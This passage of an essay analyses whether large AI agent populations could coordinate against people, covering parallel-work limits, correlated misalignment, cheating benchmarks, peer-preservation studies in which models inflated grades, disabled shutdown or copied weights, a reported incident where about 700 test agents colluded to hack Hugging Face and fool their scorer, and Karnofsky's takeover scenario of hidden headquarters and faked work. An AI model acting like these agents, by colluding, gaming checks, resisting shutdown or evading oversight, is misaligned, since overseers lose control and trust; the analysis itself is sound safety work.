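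In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) compared METR-style time horizons with data OpenAI and Google had published about their internal work. For the same models at 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. His figures imply that the models were 80% reliable only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam estimated the benchmark-based horizons from a general index of model ability, which may be a poor stand-in for METR's own measurements, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Errors from these sources would have to be very large to explain a gap of more than thirtyfold.

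Epoch AI ran the most direct test by giving models its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a collection of tasks that the staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of a colleague. In October 2026 the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available marks on average.

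A month later, Hong (2026) reported results for six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. None of the six met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

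The share of usable work could therefore be put at 82% if partial marks count, or at zero if the work must meet an employee's standard. Epoch AI is a small research organization with demanding standards, so zero is surely too low for most offices. But an answer that scores 82% is worth less than 82% of a finished one if a skilled person has to find and fix its flaws.

### Why a hundred agents don't finish a hundred times sooner

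Effective labour grows in proportion to the number of agents when their tasks are separate. A million agents can fill in a million tax returns in the time one agent takes to fill in one, but they can't fill in a single return a million times faster. Many important projects also can't be sped up in proportion to the number of agents working on them.

The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this point about computers in 1967. If a share p of a job can be split among n workers and the rest has to be done in sequence, then

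speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

If a job takes one agent 100 hours, and all but 5 of those hours can be split among agents, ten agents need 5 hours for the sequential part and 9.5 for the rest. They finish in 14.5 hours, about seven times as fast as one agent. A thousand agents need about 5 hours and 6 minutes. The job takes at least 5 hours however many agents work on it, so adding agents can never make it more than 20 times as fast.

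Real projects have a more complicated structure than this. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates a task as a network of steps, each of which can start only when the steps it depends on are finished. Whenever a working agent runs out of ready steps, a coordinator starts a new agent on another step that is ready. If three steps are ready and ten agents are available, seven have nothing to do. Even with unlimited agents, the project takes as long as its longest chain of dependent steps.

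Economists who model research often use a gentler rule, in which progress per year is proportional to

L^λ

where L is the amount of research labour and λ is a number between zero and one. At λ = 0.5, a hundred times as many agents produce ten times the progress. Economists call the loss "stepping on toes": researchers chase the same ideas, or spend their time finding out what everyone else is doing.

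The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated λ for swarms, which are large groups of AI agents working on one problem. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, quotes an example in which four agents needed twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same performance. Each used half as many tokens as the single agent, so in principle the four could finish in half the time, which implies a λ of 0.5. More generally, Ord found that using ten times as many agents had the same effect as giving a single agent three to five times as many tokens, which puts λ between about 0.5 and 0.7.

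The two rules give very different answers for large swarms:

| Agents | Speed-up if 95% of the job can be split | Speed-up at λ = 0.5 | Speed-up at λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| 100 | 17 | 10 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 32 | 126 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 1,000 | 16,000 |

With a λ of 0.5 or 0.7, the millionth agent still helps a little. Under Amdahl's law it makes practically no difference.

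### Trammell's ceiling and Naam's swarms

Philip Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, thinks there is a limit to how much adding researchers can speed up research, and that the standard growth models omit this limit. He starts from the point that an idea needs to be discovered only once. Doubling all the inputs to car production yields at least twice as many cars, but two teams that write the same paper add only one paper to the world. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026), he imagines a factory whose managers want it to build robots faster. However many engineers they hire, the factory will not be twice as productive ten minutes later, because somebody has to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

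Trammell therefore adds a quantity he calls parallelization technology, meaning everything that helps people or machines divide up research and combine the results. An accurate simulator of the factory would count, since engineers could test many changes at once, and so would Anthropic's software for running teams of agents. Effective research input is then the smaller of the research labour available and the labour this technology can absorb. If today's tools can absorb 10,000 researchers in some field, a million will make no more progress than 10,000 would.

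How fast technology advances after AI takes over research depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as the AI research population, it never limits progress. If it rises more slowly than that population but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates, but less sharply. If it rises more slowly still, automation might make technology grow faster without setting off runaway acceleration. Trammell doesn't claim to know which will happen. He says researchers have barely studied the question, and suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period to see when extra agents start to repeat each other's work.

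Copies of one model seem especially likely to duplicate one another's work. Two copies with the same instructions will write different sentences, because each token is drawn at random, but the probabilities come from the same weights, so the copies tend to have the same ideas. If 20 researchers each have an independent 5% chance of spotting the trick that solves a problem, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. If training has left a model unable to spot the trick, 20 copies are no better than one, and 20 million may not be either. Trammell writes that even a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects this weakness to be temporary, because developers can retrain copies to think differently from one another far more easily than anyone can retrain people.

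Naam (2026) had made a more empirical case in October, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, which separates speed from intelligence. He argues that more agents get through a set of problems faster but add much less to the difficulty of the problems a model can solve, and that the gains often shrink quickly or stop. He finds that the gains measured in experiments with up to 100 parallel agents are far smaller than forecasts of runaway AI progress assume. The gap becomes enormous when extrapolated to a billion agents, though nobody has data anywhere near that scale, and Naam admits that there are fewer experiments than he would like.

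One of his figures comes from inside OpenAI, where researchers used 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. Fitting a power law to this gives an exponent of about 0.1, far lower than Ord's estimate for swarms. But experiments also need chips, so the researchers may have been short of hardware, or they may have used the tokens to make each experiment better. The figure is good evidence that AI activity is a poor measure of AI output, but weaker evidence about how well agents work together.

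The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, wasn't sure how much the argument matters while the underlying models keep improving so quickly. His doubt seems right for forecasts of AI ability in general, but it is less of an answer to Karnofsky's claim that numbers alone could make human-level systems dangerous.

### What copies can do that human teams cannot

Trammell himself lists several reasons why these limits might constrain a large AI workforce less than a human one. New copies can start with the same weights and context, so once one copy has spent a week learning a project, a developer can start a thousand more that already have its notes. They don't need years of education or months to settle in. Copies can share code and experimental records directly, and they won't leave to found a rival company. No one has to persuade them to change jobs, so a coordinator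 like the one in Chai's simulation can immediately move agents from a finished step to a new one, or shut down half of them and start different ones.

Trammell expects these advantages to produce a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can usefully work together. He adds that the jump is finite, so a population that keeps multiplying could still reach the ceiling later.

Unlike adding agents, making them faster also shortens the part of a job that can't be split. In Amdahl's example, agents that work ten times as fast as a person could finish up to 200 times as fast as one person, instead of 20 times. This works if the sequential part is thinking. If it involves growing cells in a dish or waiting for a training run to end, a faster agent spends more of its time waiting. Trammell notes that AI experiments contain long sequences of computation that only better technology, such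 as faster chips, can shorten.

Karnofsky's scenario involves both work that divides well among copies and work that doesn't. Copies can easily split up attacks on a large number of badly defended computers, so a swarm could probably come close to its full effective labour. Developing a new weapon takes successive rounds of physical tests, so a hundred million copies might not be much faster than a hundred thousand.

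Evidence from Anthropic suggests that the limits on parallel work haven't stopped AI from speeding up AI research so far. METR studied the company from the inside for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), AI capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and AI itself probably accounts for most of the acceleration. METR saw no strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and METR cautioned that much of it could be read in several ways. The pace could also have doubled despite quite severe stepping on toes. At λ = 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times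 the research labour, and agents may well have supplied more than that.

One of the best-known examples of a swarm doing science is a search of DNA databases by about 950 Claude agents, which Anthropic announced in September 2026. In 21 hours, the agents found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system did. The search took about 20,000 agent-hours, roughly what one person works in ten years. Searching databases suits a swarm because each agent can take a different portion and hardly needs to wait for the others.

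Credit for the discovery is disputed. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't accuse anyone of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it doesn't train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team can't see them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If Mestre is right that people guided the search more, the agents did the searching but people supplied much of the judgement about where to look. That would fit the pattern in METR's and Epoch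 AI's tests, and it would make the 20,000 agent-hours a poor guide to what the swarm could have done alone.

### One population, two answers

Suppose 100 million frontier agents are running at once, which is within Epoch AI's range for chips shipped through 2027. In the high case they work around the clock, and in the low case they are busy half the time. Both cases base speed on GPT-5, which uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do an hour of human software work. At 35 tokens per second, that takes 48 minutes to 8 hours, so an agent works at 0.125 to 1.25 times human speed. The share of work good enough to use is a guess, set at 80% in the high case and 10% in the low case.

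| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 100 million | 100 million |
| Hours relative to a 40-hour week | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| Speed relative to a person | 0.125 | 1.25 |
| Share of work good enough to use | 10% | 80% |
| Effective labour, in human-equivalent workers | 2.6 million | 420 million |
| Effective labour as share of world labour force | 0.07% | 12% |
| Copies needed to match the world's human output | 137 billion | 860 million |

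The same 100 million copies do the work of a small country's labour force in the low case and of more than the European Union's in the high case. The world labour force is 3.6 billion, so it would take 3.6 billion copies to match human workers in number. In the high case, less than a quarter of that many copies would match their output. In the low case, agents would have to outnumber human workers 38 to 1 to do as much work.

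The cases differ by a factor of 160. The capacity to run agents recently grew 4.6-fold in a year, and at that rate it would grow 160-fold in a little over three years. The cases could be closer in time than that, since speed and quality are also improving.

The gap also narrows if all the agents work on one research problem. If they joined a field with 10,000 human researchers and λ were 0.5, the field would advance about 16 times as fast as before in the low case and about 200 times as fast in the high case. If Trammell is right about the ceiling, and the field's tools could support only a million researchers, it would advance ten times as fast in both cases.

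## Whether many agents would act together

A hundred million agents doing useful work for their owners are a workforce. They become a threat to humanity only so far as some of them are misaligned and those ones act together:

hostile force = AI population × share misaligned × share of the misaligned that act together

If 2% of 100 million agents were misaligned and a quarter of those worked together, the hostile force would number 500,000. If none of them worked together, people would face two million misaligned agents acting separately and could deal with them one at a time. A larger AI population means a larger hostile force only if the share that is misaligned and the share of those that work together don't fall enough to offset the growth, and each share could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

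### Failing separately and failing together

Knowing the average share of misaligned agents isn't enough either. Suppose that each of 100 million agents has a 1% chance of being misaligned. If the chances are independent, one agent's failure makes no other agent more likely to fail, and the total will be very close to one million. The usual measure of spread, the standard deviation, is

√(100,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 995

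so 95 times out of 100 the number of misaligned agents will be within about 2,000 of a million.

Now suppose that all 100 million agents share the same weights, that any misalignment comes from the weights, and that there is a 1% chance the weights make every agent misaligned. The average number of misaligned agents is still one million, but the actual number is either zero or 100 million.

If a takeover needs 10 million misaligned agents, it is practically impossible when agents are misaligned independently, because 10 million is about 9,000 standard deviations above the average. If the agents share weights, there is a 1% chance that enough of them are misaligned. Correlation can also lower the risk. If a takeover needed only 500,000 misaligned agents, there would almost certainly be enough in the independent case, but the chance with shared weights would still be 1%.

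That last comparison overstates the danger from independent agents, since a million agents that went wrong separately would probably want many different things. A flaw in shared weights gives every copy the same kind of aim, but even that may not make them allies. If each copy wants money in its own account, the copies are rivals, just as two equally greedy people are.

Shared weights also make testing more useful. When agents are copies of one model, a flaw found in one is present in all of them, and the developer can withdraw the model. Testing 1,000 independent agents might catch ten bad ones and would teach the developer nothing about the rest. But tests can miss rare behaviour. A flaw that appears in one situation in a million could easily go undetected in testing, then appear about 100 times if 100 million agents each faced one new situation.

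### What makes agents alike

Real agents fall somewhere between the two extremes. Copies of a model share weights and often the developer's standing instructions, but they differ in their tasks, the documents they have read, their tools and any memory of earlier sessions. A flaw in the weights may therefore affect only some copies at a time. For example, if a model lies only when it can't finish its task, only the copies that are stuck will lie. A failure at a widely used website could leave a great many copies stuck, and therefore lying, at the same moment.

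Models from different developers have different weights, but their developers train them on much of the same public text, and sometimes on one another's output. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, from a leaderboard run by the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice.

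After allowing for the models' accuracy, sharing a developer raised agreement by only two percentage points in the smaller set and seven in the larger. So most of the overlap remains when a customer switches to another company's model. More accurate models also agreed more in their mistakes, even when they had different developers and designs. When a model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

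In one simulation, 20 firms each picked a model at random to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants independently, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, would have got none.

These comparisons probably exaggerate the problem. Some wrong answers tempt humans too, and some applicants really are weaker than others, so good judges would also agree more often than chance. Making mistakes on an exam is also very different from having hostile aims. But the results make it hard to assume that different developers' models would fail independently.

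### How much models differ in cheating

Tests of cheating come closer to measuring misalignment, since an agent that cheats pursues a good score instead of what its user wanted. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports how often agents built on 20 models cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the scenarios cover 11 environments and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring system and crossing boundaries the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it.

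The table combines Gray Swan's figure for Gemini 4 Neon with rates from Faisal and from InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
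| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Google's two models differ more from each other than the better one differs from OpenAI's, so a developer's name is a poor guide to how its models behave. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations, according to its paper *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The security news site CyberScoop reports that more capable models were no more likely to cheat, and that the institute's researchers attribute the cheating to training methods. If they are right, developers may be able to reduce it by changing how they train models.

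These percentages don't show how often models cheat in ordinary use, because a test for cheating has to offer a way to cheat and many real tasks don't. If one real task in a hundred offered a way, and Grok 4.7 took it as often as it did in the tests, it would cheat on about 0.5% of its tasks. Models may also behave better when they recognize a test.

A model can also have a 50% cheating rate without half of its copies being cheats. Every copy might cheat in half the scenarios and never in the others, in which case the rate among a million agents would depend on which situations they were in. Cheating on a task is also much less serious than trying to disempower people, though the two may be connected. InternetUA mentions an August 2026 Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

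### Whether models favour their own kind

Agents could more easily act together against people if they tended to favour one another. Evidence that they do so when judging work is mixed. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reviews studies in which models rated their own writing above that of other models, and favoured models from their own family even after researchers controlled for quality. The models may simply prefer familiar text. Li et al. (2026), in *Preference Leakage*, also found that AI judges favoured models related to them. But when Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 as coding agents, neither rated code from its own company higher.

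*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models tended to favour staying in service over being replaced, even when keeping them was a security risk. The bias shrank when the prompt described the successor as a continuation of the same self, and grew when it described the two as competitors. In more realistic tests, the models favoured their own product line. That makes it a little more plausible that versions of one model would side with each other, but a preference that seems to depend on a prompt's wording would be a weak basis for secret cooperation.

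The most direct experiments test whether one model will break its instructions to protect another. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) describes tests in which an agent learned about its past dealings with another AI agent and was then given a task that threatened that agent. In some tests, it had to grade the other agent's poor work, knowing that a low mark would lead to that agent's shutdown. In others, it had to clear a server that held the other agent's weights. All eight models tested protected the other agent at least some of the time without being asked to, by inflating marks, disabling the shutdown system or copying the weights elsewhere. They did so more often for agents that had been cooperative, in up to 99% of runs.

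A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, tested five of those models and found the same tendency in most scenarios, though rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. It also replaced the threatened AI with a human employee who would be fired, and found no significant difference across four models between the protection given to humans and to AIs. In the Qwen3.5 family, which ranges from 2 to 397 billion parameters, larger models generally protected their peers less.

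So these models seem to be loyal, as colleagues, to whoever they work with, rather than siding with AIs against people. This is less worrying than the original experiment suggested, but it is still a concern because an agent in a large AI workforce would have mostly AI colleagues. A small number of hostile agents could perhaps get help from many others that have no hostile aims and are only being kind.

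### Collusion with and without a plan

Lewis Hammond and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), describe three ways groups of AI agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goals fail to cooperate. In conflict, agents fail to cooperate because their goals differ. In collusion, agents cooperate when people don't want them to. Karnofsky's scenario needs collusion on an enormous scale, which both miscoordination and conflict would hinder.

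Collusion can arise without a secret meeting, or even an intention to collude. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that where two German petrol stations competed, profit margins rose after both appeared to have adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. Each program could have learned by trial and error that undercutting its rival didn't increase profits.

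Copies of one model can also coordinate without talking if each works out what it would do in the other's place. In *Subversion via Focal Points* (2025), Olli Järviniemi asked two isolated copies of a model to prepare instructions for a programmer and for a monitor. The monitor was supposed to catch sabotaged programs in general but let the programmer's own through, so the copies had to choose the same secret signal independently. Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually failed because its copies chose different signals, though they sometimes succeeded with signals that weren't obvious. Järviniemi had told the copies to collude, so the experiment tested their ability to do so, not their willingness.

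### The Hugging Face intrusion

A much larger, unplanned demonstration came in July 2026, during an OpenAI test of hacking skill. The test ran tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Many of the tasks turned out to be impossible, and agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Some found that they could leave messages for one another on a shared internal system. They then broke into Hugging Face, largely to learn how to fool the program that would score their work.

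Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the incident on OpenAI's premises. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of the AI safety organization Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 took part in the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed that figure.

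About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased research model, and most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Shared weights weren't enough to bring a copy into the group, since most of the agents OpenAI had started never joined the board. The ones that did usually had an impossible task. But of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack took off, more than 90% joined in.

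The agents organized themselves quickly. One became a coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments, and its recruits passed work on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced back to it. They developed rules for putting an action on hold or vetoing it, and began signing messages cryptographically after one agent accidentally impersonated another. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that could only help the rest, occasionally under pressure from their peers. (Many of these volunteers believed they had already failed, so the sacrifice was cheaper than it sounds.)

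The agents were also often disorganized. They ignored holds, overwrote each other's work and spread mistaken theories. One announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Activity fell sharply on July 12, when a large number of agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, suddenly stopped running.

The agents often mentioned helping peers in their reasoning, but this was not their usual reason for attacking. In an AI-assisted analysis of 100 agents that joined at the peak, 97 wanted information about the scoring program, and 21 mentioned helping peers or the group. Agents in the same predicament needed the same thing, so nearly all of them benefited from cooperating. A researcher also told Wijk and colleagues that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some settings, which may have made them more willing to accept one another's requests.

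Agents were in the habit of using message boards before the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff traced the origins of the breach to May 7, when the company was testing an unreleased model. On July 6, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the internal system, which erased the messages earlier agents had left. The next batch of agents, started from July 7, had new message boards by the end of July 8. These agents can't have learned the idea from the erased messages, so either they reinvented it because they think alike, or training had rewarded the habit and left it in their weights. In both cases, the cause was something the copies shared, which deleting the messages didn't remove.

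The number of agents matters most for whether they act together, because a single agent can start a message board that hundreds join. If each agent had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of starting one (an invented figure), the chance that at least one would do so would be 1% among 100 agents, 63% among 10,000 and 99% among 50,000. In a large population, some agent is likely to start something that few agents would, and communication then spreads it to agents that would never have started anything.

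The intrusion is strong evidence for one half of Karnofsky's premise about coordination, since hundreds of agents were able and willing to work together on something they knew their developer hadn't allowed. It is weak evidence for the other half, because the agents didn't wait until they could win and made little effort to hide from people. They were trying to pass a test, and most of them probably had no goal that would have outlasted it. Wijk and colleagues had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, although copies of that model had taken part. They warn that it made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying.

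### The balance of power

If rival companies and governments all have AI, any group of hostile systems may face others at least as strong. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky calls this a reasonable objection to many horror stories about AI. He replies that only the totals for AIs and humans matter, but he assumes that the AI systems would side with one another.

But two groups of AI systems whose goals conflict with people's may also have goals that conflict with each other's. They might still prefer dividing the world between them to leaving people in charge, though each would have to worry that the other would turn on it after they won, and either might get a better deal from people. In Karnofsky's scenario, AI systems recruit human allies by promising to treat them well, and humans could make promises to AI systems too.

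Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, has made the most detailed case that people can prevent such alliances. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed asking several different AI systems important questions and having others criticize their answers. Any one critic could expose a deception, so a conspiracy would have to include all of them. People could make that harder by training the systems differently, giving them opposing objectives, and using systems that keep no memory between tasks and so have little chance to reach an agreement over time.

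The arithmetic supports Drexler's argument if the systems decide independently. If each has a 90% chance of going along with a conspiracy, a group of 20 has a 12% chance of keeping it secret, and a group of 50 has a 0.5% chance. If the systems are copies that all decide the same way, the chance is 90% for a group of any size.

The Hugging Face agents behaved much more like copies. If each of the 700 attackers had independently had a 1% chance of alerting a human, the chance of at least one alert would have been 99.9%, but there were none. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered raising the alarm, and some of those thought it wasn't their job or saw no way to do it. Many agents recognized that the attack was wrong, and at least one refused to take part, but it didn't report the others.

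This was hardly a fair test of Drexler's proposal, because nearly all the agents were copies of one model, they could store plans on the board, and nobody had given them a reason to expose one another. But it does show a gap in the simple version of his argument. A dissenter has to speak up to break a conspiracy, not just stay out of it. Developers could make dissenters more likely to speak up by giving agents an easy way to report problems and training them to use it.

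Another objection is that whatever would let AI systems check one another's intentions, such as the ability to inspect another system's inner workings, should also help people check them. Karnofsky had remarked that AI systems could coordinate by email, but if they can, a person can pretend to be an AI and ask about the plan, or read the emails. On this view, it would be a mistake to assume that AI systems would find it easy to trust each other while people found it impossible to oversee them. Karnofsky replied that good oversight techniques couldn't be taken for granted, and that the question was outside the scope of his essay.

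The Hugging Face case supports both sides to some extent. The agents' messages were open enough that investigators could later reconstruct most of what had happened. But the agents used the board for several days while the people who could have stopped them weren't reading it. Open messages help people only if someone reads them, and a population of millions of agents would produce a great many. The agents also trusted one another long before they could check one another's identities, which suggests that copies may need less proof of good faith than the objection assumes. Once they began signing messages, it would have been harder for a human to pose as one of them.

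### What several developers' models would achieve

If shared weights are the danger, using models from several developers is an obvious safeguard. The example of 100 million agents shows how much this could help. Suppose each model has an independent 1% chance of being misaligned and runs an equal share of the agents, and a takeover still needs 10 million of them.

| Models in use | Agents per model | Chance that at least one model is misaligned | Chance of at least 10 million misaligned agents |
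|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 million | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 20 million | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 10 million | 10% | 10% |
| 20 | 5 million | 18% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 1 million | 63% | 1 in 13 million |

Going from one model to ten increases the danger by this measure, because each of the ten has enough copies to attempt a takeover alone, which makes ten possible attempts instead of one. Having several models reduces the danger only when each model accounts for too small a share of the agents to succeed without another's help.

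However, the table leaves out the agents that aren't misaligned. If only one model is in use and it is misaligned, people have no AI systems on their side. If one model in ten is misaligned, 90 million agents might help stop the other 10 million, and the misaligned agents could then need many more than 10 million to win. If they needed more than half of all agents, the chance of their having enough would be 1% with one model and about one in five billion with ten. Using several models therefore makes a limited failure more likely and a total one much less likely. That seems a good trade if people can recover from the limited failure and can get the 90 million agents working for them in time.

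The figure of one in five billion holds only if the models fail independently. If a tenth of each model's 1% risk came from a cause common to all of them, such as a flawed training method that every developer had copied, the chance that all ten would fail together would be about one in a thousand. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that common causes are important, and may be becoming more so as models improve. Using models from more developers would do little to reduce the risk from these causes.

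Diversity can also mean using worse models. A workforce split equally between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash would cheat in about 32% of runs by Gray Swan's measure, compared with 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra alone. A company would accept that only if it were very worried about correlated failure, and it would do better to look for a second model that is nearly as well behaved as GPT-6.2 Astra.

Different models can also collude. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face attack alongside copies of the research model, which had different weights. Both models came from OpenAI, so the case doesn't show whether a rival company's agents would have joined in, stayed out or told someone.

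## How a large AI population could overpower humans

Suppose the safeguards against collusion have failed, and people have filled the economy with hundreds of millions of AI agents that want to disempower them and can act together. It doesn't follow that the agents would win. Karnofsky describes how they might in the appendix to his Cold Takes essay. AI systems spread because they are profitable, and behave well while they are weak. With human help they get hold of property where nobody can shut them down, build up equipment, and then act together. He calls the scenario speculative. Its purpose is to persuade readers not to count on any one way of stopping such a population, such as switching off servers. (He also describes a takeover that starts with only a few copies, which works quite differently.)

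### Spreading through the economy and waiting

At first, people are mostly responsible for expanding the number of AIs and their role. The company with the first human-level system runs hundreds of millions of copies to make money and to find ways to run more. Other organizations adopt them, and eventually AI systems take part in major business decisions, drive vehicles and perhaps fly military drones. Karnofsky points out that several hundred million copies would be more than 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel, and more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves.

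Only a large AI population could be inside most companies, hospitals and ministries at once, though one brilliant system could still do a lot of damage in one company. Switching off a population that widespread would also be disruptive. In the high case worked out earlier, 100 million agents do as much work as 12% of the world's labour force. A government that turned them off would lose all that work overnight, so it would first want very good evidence that they were dangerous. Karnofsky doesn't expect scattered incidents of AI systems causing trouble to make the world stop using them.

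A plan is harder to keep secret in a large AI population than in a small one, because any agent could give it away. Karnofsky grants that people would probably get some warning, but he doubts they could act on it in time, because civil wars and revolutions also have warning signs, and people still go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of success.

Unlike human rebels, AI systems also face regular replacement, because companies release new models every few months and retire the old ones. A population that planned to wait five years would have to pass its aims on to a series of successors, each of which the developer had trained afresh, and perhaps better. That gives the AIs a reason to act early. But if the capacity to run agents keeps growing severalfold a year, and the successors do share the same aims, each year of waiting makes the population several times as large.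 It isn't obvious which consideration would matter more.

### Somewhere safe from shutdown

While the agents run in ordinary data centres, people who discovered the plot could attack or disconnect the sites with most of the servers. Karnofsky concludes that the agents would need at least one "AI headquarters", property where they could safely run servers and factories. They might persuade, deceive or threaten people into renting it for them. It would then officially belong to humans, and the authorities would have trouble telling it from any other business. Or the agents might stay in the ordinary data centres and fake evidence that they were doing their jobs.

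Large numbers make it easier for AI agents to fake normal work while diverting effort elsewhere. If each of 100 million agents diverted 1% of its time, the hidden effort would equal a million agents working full time, and an employer who checked any one of them would find it 99% as productive as expected. Large numbers help less with recruiting humans. If the agents approached 10 million people and one in 100,000 agreed to help, they would gain 100 allies, but 9,999,900 people would have heard the offer and refused.

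Karnofsky thinks a headquarters could house a huge AI population in a small space, possibly underground, but the power needs of current hardware make that doubtful. Artificial Analysis's figures imply 61,400 cheap agents per megawatt, and Li and Bye's imply 11 to 58 cheap agents for each frontier one. At those rates, a hidden site drawing 10 megawatts, a plausible supply for a large factory, could run roughly 11,000 to 56,000 frontier agents. Under the rates of work assumed earlier, they would do the work of 300 to 230,000 people. That could be a formidable company or criminal organization, but it is far smaller than the human population.

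Running 100 million frontier agents would take 18 to 94 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total capacity of OpenAI's data centres at 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so a headquarters housing all the agents would need 10 to 50 times as much. Better chips will lower these figures, but for now a population large enough for the argument from numbers to apply is too large to hide in one place.

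Renting that much hardware would also attract attention. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. AI systems can do work worth that much, since Anthropic's revenue was running at $30 billion a year by the end of March 2026, but that money goes to Anthropic. Hostile agents would have to divert it or earn similar sums through front companies, which would then have to buy computing power in deals large enough to make the news.

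But the headquarters might not have to stay hidden. Karnofsky suggests that it could acquire enough weapons and human allies to make an attack unattractive, as many small countries have. It could also make a deal with a government. The philosopher Simon Goldstein thinks weak states would be at particular risk. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, he notes research finding that civil wars are more common where political institutions are weak, and he suggests that a successful AI uprising in such a country could create an AI state. People would then have to decide whether to go to war with a country, which is much harder than deciding whether to disconnect a building.

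### Could people pull the plug?

Large AI data centres are few and easy to spot. They depend on people for electricity, cooling water, repairs and new chips, and their backup generators typically have fuel for only a day or two.

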